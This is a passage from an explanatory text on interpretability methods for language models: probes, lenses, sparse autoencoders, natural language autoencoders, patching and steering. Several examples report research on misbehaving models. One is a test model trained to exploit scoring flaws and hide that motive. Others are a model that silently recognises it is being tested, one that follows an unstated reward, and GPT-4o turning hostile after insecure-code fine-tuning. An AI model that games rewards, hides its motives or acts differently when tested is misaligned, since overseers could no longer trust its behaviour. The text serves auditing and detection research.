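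An investigator can check a ranking of training examples by changing the highest-ranked ones and retraining the model. Goodfire, an interpretability company, did this for a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers released intermediate versions. The behaviour emerged in a stage of training that uses pairs of responses, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. To compare several attribution methods, Goodfire used each one to rank the training pairs. It then removed the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, or swapped their labels, and repeated that stage of training from the version just before it. It measured how often the new model responded harmfully to 120 prompts it had not seen, compared with a model retrained on the unchanged data. Unlike most of the evidence about the goblins, this experiment tests the suspected cause by changing it, but it can't show what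 any single example contributed because it changes 30,000 together.

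## Reading what the model represents inside

Editing messages can show that chess moves make the chess club's model reply in Russian, and a search of the training data might find a Russian chess magazine. The steps between the message and the reply are in the model's activations. Several methods turn these activations into probabilities, words or whole sentences. Most of them work on the residual stream vector at one token position after one layer, written *h* in the formulas below.

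### Probes for a known concept

Suppose an engineer suspects that the chess club's model represents whether a message contains a chess game. A linear probe can test this. The engineer collects several thousand messages, labels each one "game" or "no game", and records *h* at the last token. A standard fitting procedure then finds a direction *w* and a number *b* for which

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

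is close to 1 for messages with a game and close to 0 for the others. For a new message, the probe returns *p*, the estimated probability that it contains a game.

A probe can score well without detecting the concept. If *h* has 768 numbers, a probe can perfectly separate almost any set of 769 examples, even with labels assigned by coin toss, so the engineer should judge it only by its accuracy on new examples. A probe may also detect something that merely accompanies the concept. If the messages with chess games are longer than the rest, *w* may track length, which the engineer can test by adding long messages without chess.

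A probe can also show how widely a network spreads information across its neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) limited their probes to *k* neurons and varied *k*. If a probe that uses one neuron does almost as well as one that uses them all, that neuron carries most of the information. The researchers found such neurons in the middle layers for some broad properties of a text, such as being in French. In the early layers, their probes could read many properties only from combinations of neurons.

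### Reading activations as words

The logit lens needs no labels and no training. A model normally produces its logits by rescaling the vector after the last layer and multiplying it by a matrix, W_U. The logit lens does this to a vector from an earlier layer:

logit lens(h) = W_U norm(h)

The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, as if the remaining layers added nothing. Listing the top tokens at each layer shows roughly how a prediction develops. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, gives an example from a small open-weight Gemma model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". At first the top tokens are fillers such as "been" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. "Spider" isn't in the prompt, so the lens has revealed an intermediate step, like Texas in the question about Dallas.

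The logit lens often returns gibberish in early layers because it decodes every layer as if all layers used the same coordinates. Suppose *h* has only two numbers, and the last layer uses the first for "cat" and the second for "dog". If layer 5 reverses them and later layers swap them back, the vector (1, 0) at layer 5 means "dog", but the logit lens returns "cat".

Researchers at Anthropic introduced a correction in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, first estimates what the remaining layers usually do to a vector. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Here each entry shows how much one number in the final vector would change if one number in *h* increased slightly. The researchers compute this table for a thousand ordinary prompts, for the effect of each position *t* on itself and on every later position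 *t′*, and average the results:

J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t

They then apply the model's usual last step:

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

In the two-number example, J swaps the numbers back and the lens returns "dog". If J leaves every vector unchanged, the formula gives the same ranking as the logit lens.

The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and keeps an activation's general tendency to make the model use a word. Because the average includes later positions, the lens can detect a concept that would appear in the output only several sentences later. The lens therefore lists words that the activation makes more likely from this point on, and the next token may not be among them. On the spider prompt, "spiders" appears at layer 21, well before it appears in the logit lens.

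Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives examples from Claude models. The top words included "ERROR" for code with a bug that nobody had pointed out, and "injection" and "fake" for search results that contained a hidden attempt to manipulate the model. When the researchers told a model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

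An older method, the tuned lens, also fits a map for each layer, but trains each map to match the model's final output. As a result, it predicts the answer well but tends to miss the intermediate steps.

The J-lens finds only concepts that a single token can name. Its results are mostly noise for roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers it just returns the next token. A word's absence from the results is also weak evidence that the model isn't using the concept. The researchers gave a model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model used this property to produce a suitable adjective, but "adjective" was not among the lens's top words at any position. It did appear among them when the researchers asked which part of speech came next.

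The lens also covers only a small part of each activation. The researchers tried to rebuild activations from at most about 25 of the directions that the lens assigns to words. These combinations never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

### What outside reviewers made of the Jacobian lens

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment. According to *J-Space*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache see strong evidence that the model makes some information available for many different uses, as the "global workspace" theory of the human mind describes. They also list large differences between the model and a brain, such as the model's lack of ongoing activity that feeds back on itself.

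In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a researcher who audits Google's Gemini models tested the J-lens. The reviewer accepts that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the lens gives access to part of it, but expects the lens to be good for generating hypotheses about strange behaviour and less good for confirming them. The reviewer also expects it to miss important things and produce many false positives, some from errors in the method and some from people misreading the list of words it produces.

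The reviewer's group repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. Some of the multilingual experiments worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because the model is weaker or because the group made mistakes. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, and the group noticed that one meaning "what does this mean" kept appearing on ambiguous sentences, such as lines of verse that looked like prose. If English-language models represent the same thing, a lens limited to single English tokens can't detect it.

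### Readable information may be unused

Probes and lenses can show that an activation contains some information, but not that the model uses that information to produce the output in question. An experiment described by Anthropic illustrates the difference.

The researchers gave a Claude model a passage in Spanish and several tasks that depended on the language. They could read "Spanish" with the J-lens in every task. They then replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model now answered "French" when asked to name the language, and switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish.

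Someone who had correctly read "Spanish" in the activations might have wrongly concluded that this representation was making the model write in Spanish. The model must also have represented the language in some other form, which the swap didn't change.

The J-lens is somewhat less prone to this problem than a probe, because it is built from effects on the model's output. But those effects are averages over a thousand other prompts, so a word at the top of the list may still play no role in how the model processes the prompt at hand.

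### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A probe can detect only a concept the researcher has chosen to look for, and a lens can show only what corresponds to a word. To list everything in an activation, a researcher has to know what its parts are. Treating each neuron as one part doesn't always work, because a neuron can respond to unrelated concepts. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) gives a reason why a network might mix concepts like this.

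Two neurons can store three concepts if each concept is a direction in the plane and the directions are 120 degrees apart. The reading for a concept is the dot product of the activation and the concept's direction, with negative results replaced by zero. If only A is present, with a strength of 1, its reading is 1, and the readings for B and C go from −0.5 to zero, so all three are correct. If A and B are both present with a strength of 1, they interfere and both readings fall to 0.5.

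Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often concepts occur together. If A and B are each present in 1% of inputs, independently of each other and of the other concepts, they occur together in only one input in 10,000, so the network gains a third concept and rarely makes an error. Larger networks do even better. A space of 768 dimensions has room for far more than 768 concepts, because two random directions in it typically have a cosine of about 1/√768, or 0.036, and so barely interfere. But each neuron then takes part in a largely arbitrary mix of unrelated concepts, so looking at one neuron in isolation reveals little.

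Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) try to undo this mixing. An SAE converts *h* into a much longer list of feature strengths *f*, most of them zero, and then rebuilds *h* from that list:

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the matrices W_e and W_d and the offsets *b* to make this loss small:

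loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises using many features or strong ones. For each activation, the SAE returns a short list of active features with their strengths. The features have no names at first, so a person or another model has to label each one by reading the texts in which it is most active.

The researcher's choice of λ affects how many features appear. For example, an SAE might be able to describe an activation with one feature of strength 2, leaving a squared error of 0.5, or with three features of total strength 3, leaving an error of 0.1. With λ at 0.1, the losses are 0.7 and 0.4, so three features are better. With λ at 1, they are 2.5 and 3.1, so one feature is better. The number of concepts in the result is therefore partly the researcher's choice, as Williams and colleagues pointed out.

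An SAE can also lack a feature for the concept that matters. Anthropic researchers trained a test model to exploit supposed flaws in the way AI developers score responses, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. An SAE trained on ordinary text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for flaws in scoring, the concept that explained all the odd behaviour. Labels can mislead too, since a feature's strongest examples may not be typical of it. SAEs also find plausible features in networks with random weights, so a sensible label is weak evidence that the model learned the concept.

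### Descriptions in ordinary language

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe an activation in sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt in which the activation *h* replaces one token's vector, and writes a few paragraphs of text, *z*. The second copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one *h* came from. It receives *z* but not *h*, and has to reproduce *h*.

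Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the training can't compare *z* with a right answer. It compares the vectors:

L = average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

Ordinary training makes the reconstructor more accurate. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward for texts that lead to a smaller error. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

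FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the remaining squared error is 30% of what guessing the average would produce, so the description leaves out a fair amount of each activation.

Nothing in the loss requires *z* to be readable or true. The verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a code that people can't read, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin by training both copies on summaries of texts. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries after being asked to imagine what a language model would be processing at that point in the text. This training alone brings the FVE to about 0.3 or 0.4. It also makes the descriptions sound like an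 account of a mind at work, whether or not they are accurate.

To check for hidden codes, the researchers paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mainly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

The main advantage of NLAs is that they can reveal things nobody thought to look for. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), AI auditors tried to find the chocolate-loving test model's hidden motivation without access to its training data. They succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. As in other auditing games, special training had probably made the motivation easier to find.

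Anthropic has also used NLAs to look for signs that a model represents internally, but doesn't mention, that it is being tested. These signs appeared on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The measure moved in the expected direction when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic, so it is reasonable to use it for comparing tests. But 26% isn't an estimate of how often the model recognised the benchmark, because no one can observe the true rate to check the measure against it.

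An NLA's findings can depend on which layer it is applied to. In the chocolate-loving model, descriptions from just before the middle layer mentioned flaws in scoring, while those from two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned the individual habits but not the idea that connected them.

An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so covering more than about ten thousand tokens of a transcript is impractical. Training also takes a lot of computing power. For a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Methods for reading a model's internal representations differ greatly in how much work they require and which questions they suit.

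| Method | What it requires | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labelled examples of the concept | Checking for one known concept, on every token if necessary |
| Logit lens | Only the model's weights | A quick look at how a prediction forms in the later layers |
| Jacobian lens | Gradients for a set of ordinary prompts; ten are nearly as good as a thousand | Finding intermediate steps that a single token can name |
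| Sparse autoencoder | Training a second network on many activations and labelling its features | Listing possible concepts without a question in mind, and comparing many texts |
| Natural language autoencoder | Training two copies of the model | Suggesting hypotheses about a few puzzling passages |

### When a description is invented

NLA descriptions often contain false details. While a model completed a couplet about a rabbit and a carrot, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that verbalizers make false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and that this rate stays roughly flat during training even as the descriptions become more informative.

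The researchers used another model to split descriptions into separate claims and check each against the original text. Claims about the theme were more often true than claims about details. Most false claims were still on the right subject. For a passage on Korean historical records, for instance, a description named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real collection of such records that the passage didn't mention.

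The training method may explain this. The verbalizer's reward depends on how close the rebuilt vector is to the original. Getting the subject wrong would produce a vector far from the original, but naming the wrong chronicle from the right dynasty may add very little error, or even reduce it. When the researchers deleted single claims from descriptions, on average, removing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, and removing a false claim about the right subject did more damage than removing an unrelated one. But for any particular claim, the change in error was too noisy to show whether the claim was true.

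The researchers also ran the NLA separately on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often the claims about the final token appeared in the earlier descriptions. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. This makes sense if the model carries real information from token to token while the verbalizer makes up new details each time. However, the ten descriptions are not independent evidence, because the same verbalizer writes all of them from similar activations and can repeat the same mistake.

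All these checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can verify by reading it. An investigator usually cares more about claims such as "the model is planning to conceal this", and there is nothing to compare those with. The verbalizer is a complete language model, so it could also use an activation to infer something the model under study never worked out. A probe or an SAE is much less able to do that.

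### Why Claude answered in Russian

During training, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered prompts written entirely in English in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated this by examining the model's activations first and then its training data.

The researchers first ran an NLA on a transcript in which the model replied in Russian. The descriptions portrayed the user as a non-native English speaker whose first language was Russian. "Russian" already appeared in descriptions of tokens before the word "vodka" in the prompt. Since a model can't use later tokens, "vodka" could not have been the reason, though it looked like an obvious cue. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

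They then counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language in each of five transcripts, with switches to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The language of the coming reply appeared persistently, well before the model wrote anything in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. This rules out the NLA simply adding language names to its descriptions indiscriminately.

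The early and persistent mentions made the researchers suspect faulty data from supervised fine-tuning. Suppose somebody translates a Russian prompt into English but leaves the response in Russian. A model trained on this pair is penalized unless it gives a high probability to Russian words after the English prompt. It can reduce the penalty by learning to detect traces of the original language, such as an unusual phrase or a local detail. Trained on enough such pairs, it might find traces where there are none. The researchers searched the training data and found pairs of this kind.

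The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. The vodka edit was a real test, but it showed only that this word wasn't necessary in one prompt, and the actual cue remains unknown. The counts from the five transcripts are observational, and because all five ended in a switch, they can't show how often the same descriptions appear when the model goes on to answer in English. NLAs tend to be right about recurring themes, such as Russian in this case. It is less certain that the model represented the *user* as a Russian speaker, because a model preparing a Russian reply for some other reason might produce similar descriptions.

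The researchers also did not test whether the representation of Russian caused the model to reply in Russian. In other cases they edited an NLA description, turned the change into a direction and used it to steer the model, but they report no such experiment here. The test would matter because, in the Spanish passage, a readable representation of the language had no effect on the language the model wrote in.

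The last step, from the faulty pairs to the behaviour, is plausible but also untested. Anthropic's summary describes the pairs as training data "that caused this". The paper makes the weaker claim that finding them corroborated the hypothesis. It doesn't report retraining the model without the pairs to see whether the switching stopped. A check that needs no retraining would be to count the faulty pairs for each language. If they caused the problem, languages with more of them should generally appear more often in the unwanted replies.

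It is also unclear how much the NLA contributed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cannot easily imagine a question that would have led a supervised method to the same observation. But the older Claude models that Karvonen and colleagues tested could usually guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Still, the NLA gave the researchers a reason to look for this fault first. The J-lens may be less useful here. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* notes that an auditing agent using it did much worse on language switching than on most other cases, though the answers treated as correct came from earlier NLA investigations and may be wrong.

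### Are neurons readable after all?

SAEs became popular because researchers believed that superposition made single neurons unreadable. Cammarata, who had helped establish that belief, rejected it in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from Goodfire. He argues that he and his colleagues misread the original evidence, and that most neurons have a function a person can describe.

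Some of that evidence came from InceptionV1. Cammarata now thinks that the neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape that both have in common. In another well-known case, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons so that later layers could recover it, but he reports that no later neuron uses that combination. He also made ordinary improvements to the network's architecture, without changing its size or training data, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, when almost none had been before. If a shortage of neurons had caused the network to mix concepts, the mixing should have persisted, because the number of neurons hadn't changed.

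His main figure for language models comes from Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he treats these two "poles" separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Earlier studies found far fewer interpretable neurons. One that he started at OpenAI in 2023 put the share at about 1.7% by its most generous measure.

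Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixtures to neurons extending what they detect. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things. On the superposition account, by contrast, the combination would be arbitrary.

He calls the percentages preliminary and says they depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before one ignores it. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting these as one job is reasonable, but a reader who already has a theme in mind can connect almost any two things.

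*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises responses to the essay that MIT Technology Review collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that it gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. He estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that researchers still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter.

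*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), the essay's companion study, examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only some of its neurons, grouped into "experts", for each token. The researchers set the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations to zero, and the model's loss, its average error in predicting text, rose by only 2.9%. This supports ignoring weak activations for most purposes. But a small average change could hide a large one in rare outputs, which are often what an investigator wants to explain. AI agents also wrote descriptions of neurons, and a second model using these descriptions could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons combine unrelated functions.

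The sparsity figure came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but more neurons overall. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Even if each neuron is readable, someone explaining a single token has to read more of them in a larger model.

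In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the token "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. Across their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% of cases or fewer. However, making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons.

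These results cast doubt on the strong claim that neurons are hopelessly mixed, at least for their strongest activations. They don't refute Hilton, because we can describe a neuron without explaining the computation it is part of. Similarly, engineers know what every transistor in the MOS 6502 does, but Jonas and Kording's experiments on those transistors didn't reveal how the chip works.

Even if every MLP neuron had a single clear function, the neurons' contributions would still overlap in the residual stream. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 MLP neurons, and each adds its own direction to a stream with 768 dimensions, where at most 768 directions can be perpendicular to one another. A researcher who starts from the stream would therefore still need some way to separate the contributions.

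## Testing suspected causes by changing the model's internals

Reading a language in a model's activations did not reveal which tasks relied on it, but swapping "Spanish" for "French" did. An intervention like this replaces part of the computation while the model runs and measures how the output changes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, define the effect of a part *o* roughly as follows:

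effect of o = F(with õ in place of o) − F(with o left alone)

Here *o* might be the output of one attention head, õ is the value the researcher replaces it with, and F is a number that summarises the model's output, such as the logit of one token. The result depends heavily on the choice of õ and F.

Even in a very small model, a convincing interpretation can fail this kind of test. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me* describes a model with about 600,000 weights that adds three-digit numbers. Linear probes could read the carried digits from its activations almost perfectly. The essay then reports an experiment that moved the activations of components that seemed to perform the computation from one sum to another. Some of these components did not have the predicted effect on sums that had not been used to select them.

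### Removing a component

Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what changes. To do this, researchers commonly replace the component's output with zero, the output's average over many prompts (mean ablation), or the component's output on another prompt (resample ablation).

The choice can reverse the result. In the chess club's model, *d* is the logit of the Russian opening word minus that of the English one, and it is 0.3 for the message with five moves. Suppose one attention head adds 1.2 to *d* on this message, 0.8 on messages without chess, and 1.0 on average. If nothing else in the model reacts, the three ablations give

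zero: 0.3 − 1.2 = −0.9 (English)

mean: 0.3 − 1.2 + 1.0 = 0.1 (Russian)

resample: 0.3 − 1.2 + 0.8 = −0.1 (English)

Zero ablation also removes the 0.8 that the head adds to every message, which has nothing to do with chess. Mean ablation removes only the difference between the head's output on this message and its average output. Resampling from a message without chess removes the difference between the head's outputs on the two messages, so it comes closest to testing what the club's secretary wants to know.

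Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that zero has no special meaning as a replacement for an activation, and consider the mean slightly more principled. In most situations, they recommend replacing activations with those from a second prompt.

### Copying activations between two runs

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a researcher studying how a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on that prompt and on "The Louvre is in", saves the activations from one run, then repeats the other run with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart. Doing this for every layer and position shows where the copied activation affects the output.

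Copying an activation from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run tests whether that activation is *sufficient* to bring back "Rome". Researchers call this denoising because it puts a clean activation into an altered run. Copying from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run, called noising, tests whether the original activation was *necessary* for "Rome". Noising is the same operation as resample ablation.

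Patching can find only the parts of a model that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Both landmark prompts are English statements about a location, so the components that represent these shared features have much the same activations in both runs, and copying them changes little. Comparing the English prompt with an Italian translation could show where the model represents the language, and comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" could show what makes it name a city.

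Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with prompts that differ only slightly, then confirming a hypothesis on a wide range of prompts. The chess club's messages with four and five moves are a good pair to start with, but deleting a move shifts every later token, so the positions in the two runs no longer match. Replacing the fifth move with an ordinary word of the same number of tokens avoids this.

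### What a restored share of 0.75 means

For the landmark prompts, a natural output measure is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Suppose this difference is 4 on the clean Colosseum run and −2 on the altered Louvre run. The researcher copies one activation from the clean run into the altered run, and the difference rises to 2.5. The restored share is

(patched − altered) / (clean − altered) = (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75

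This shows only that, for these two prompts and this measure, restoring that one activation is enough to recover three quarters of the difference. It doesn't mean that the component accounts for 75% of it, since the shares recovered by restoring different components need not add up to 1.

Restoring one component at a time can miss components the model needs, as a toy circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda shows. The circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron detects the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". The altered prompt consists of two random words. Restoring the neuron alone gives a share of 1, because its clean activation already includes the head's effect. Restoring the head alone gives a share of 0 because "Peace" is still missing, even though the model needs both the head and the neuron.

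The logit difference can also rise without any recovery of the original answer. Suppose the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" were 14 and 10 on the clean run, and 9 and 11 on the altered run. Patched logits of 13 and 10.5 would be a real recovery of "Rome". Patched logits of 9 and 6.5 give the same difference of 2.5, but only because the patch has lowered the logit of "Paris". Checking each token's logit separately distinguishes the two cases.

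The restored share depends on the measure used. If "Rome" and "Paris" were the only possible tokens, the probability of "Rome" would be 98% on the clean run, 12% on the altered run and 92% after patching, for a restored share of 0.93. The recovery is complete if the only measure is which token ranks first. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, because each component adds to the residual stream and so its effect on the logits is roughly additive. The same contribution can change a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

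The choice of metric also matters in real experiments. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL to find where the model recalls facts. The last token of the subject looked more important when the effect was measured by probability than when it was measured by logit difference.

### Necessity, sufficiency and redundancy

Suppose two components in the chess club's model can each make it reply in Russian without the other. Removing only one changes nothing, because the other is still there, but removing both turns the reply into English. Removing them one at a time is therefore as misleading as deleting single moves from the 20-move message.

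Patching in the other direction shows that each component is sufficient, though neither is necessary. The four-move message normally gets an English reply, but the reply switches to Russian if the researcher copies in the activation of A alone or B alone from the five-move run. If the model had needed A and B together, each would be necessary and neither sufficient, as the table shows.

| How A and B work | Remove A from the five-move run | Remove both | Restore A in the four-move run | Restore both |
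|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | Russian | English | Russian | Russian |
| The model needs both | English | English | English | Russian |

Restoring components therefore finds redundant parts that removal misses, but it misses cooperating parts that removal finds. Removing components in pairs would also find A and B, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of components. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, and redundancy may involve more than two components.

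Some components take over only after another one fails. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a well-known case. In the prompt, John and Mary go shopping, and the text stops just before naming the person John gave some milk to. The next word should be "Mary", and certain attention heads copy that name to the output. When researchers ablate one of these heads, backup heads that normally contribute little start copying the name, much as each side of a mouse's motor cortex can restore the other.

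This compensation is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which it made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, ablating a head that adds 2 to the correct logit would lower that logit by only 0.6. A researcher can detect the gap by also calculating the head's direct contribution to the logits on an unaltered run. Backup heads explain why the behaviour survives ablation, but not the original output, which they did little to produce.

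Some attention heads consistently make the correct answer less likely, and removing them improves performance. A researcher who has found half of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones may therefore seem to have explained the whole behaviour.

### Steering, and editing a description

Steering adds a chosen direction *v* to an activation, with a strength α:

h ← h + α v

Steering tests whether adding a chosen vector, multiplied by a scale factor α, to the model's activations changes its behaviour. Researchers increase α until the effect is clear or the text becomes incoherent. They should compare the result with the effect of adding a random vector of the same length, since any large enough addition will change something.

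A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation in words and rebuilds the activation from the description, offers an unusual way to choose *v*. A researcher edits the description and rebuilds the activation from both versions. The difference Δ between the two results becomes the steering direction:

h ← h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the couplet about a carrot, which Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends with "rabbit". At the end of the first line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing every "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and used the edit to steer the model at that one token. When the steering vector was at least half as long as the activation, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house".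 The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The researchers also replaced the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, when done at a layer where earlier research had found that the model plans rhymes. They suggest that in Opus 4.6 the plan may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens.

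The mouse result has a simpler explanation. The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the steering direction may just have made the model more likely to write "mouse", whether or not it had planned a rhyme.

An experiment with numbers avoids this problem. The user asks Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt (the model's background instructions) contains a formula that rewards even ones. The model always gives an odd number without the formula but almost always gives an even one when the formula is present, and it never mentions the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description of the formula's last token. They averaged the resulting direction over five descriptions and used it to steer the model at that token only. This raised the rate of odd answers more than steering with a random direction did, and every answer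 was still a number.

This is the stronger test because the edit doesn't contain the answer. Making the word "penalty" more likely would not by itself turn 42 into 43. For the edit to work, the rest of the model has to use the altered information about the reward when choosing a number. We would expect the edit to work if the NLA had described something the model was using.

A hint of punishment might have made the model more obedient in general, which would also explain the edit's effect, because the user asked for an odd number. Changing the formula to reward *odd* numbers would test this. If the edit reverses what the model represents about the reward, it should now make odd answers rarer, whereas general obedience would keep them common. The behaviour also varies with the size of the reward and with rounding, and the researchers could not reproduce it on Anthropic's public service.

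### Effects that the intervention creates

Interventions can put a model into a state that never occurs in normal use. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) comes with a warning that zero ablation does this by construction and that patching can do it too. Replacing an activation with its mean can cause the same problem. If a component outputs 10 on half the prompts and 20 on the rest, its mean of 15 never occurs, so later layers were not trained to handle it. Patching copies an activation that did occur, but combines it with others that may never have accompanied it. Resampling from many prompts makes the result less likely to depend on one unusual combination.

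Patching a single direction can also activate a dormant pathway, a connection that could affect the output but normally doesn't. Suppose part of the chess model's activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for five moves and −1 for four, but it doesn't affect any later component. The second is 0 on every ordinary message, but if it rose to 1, a later component would make the model output Russian. The activation is (1, 0) for five moves and (−1, 0) for four.

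A researcher suspects the diagonal direction (1, 1) and copies only the position along this diagonal from the five-move run into the four-move run. This adds (1, 1) to the activation:

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The reply switches to Russian, even though neither number controls the language in normal use. The first tracks the moves without affecting anything, and the second has an effect only because the patch moved it from 0. The diagonal therefore only seems to carry the count of moves that controls the language. Copying in the other direction turns (1, 0) into (0, −1). If the dormant component ignores negative values, the reply to the five-move message stays in Russian, which should make the researcher suspicious. Copying both numbers in full would also have exposed the mistake, because (1, 0) has no effect in either run.

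Steering has a related weakness. Adding a direction might change a behaviour even if that direction plays little part when the behaviour arises on its own. To check whether it does play a part, researchers have to remove the direction from a model that already shows the behaviour. They have tried both adding and removing directions in studies of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly more widely.

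### From insecure code to a toxic persona

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, including arguments for enslaving humans. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that this happened in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a broader set of 48. When Betley's group presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the hostility largely disappeared, so the code alone was not responsible.

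In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside the model. They first showed that the effect is not specific to code. Training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance also produced it, as did reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. Because a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, they suspected that training was drawing on a representation the model already had.

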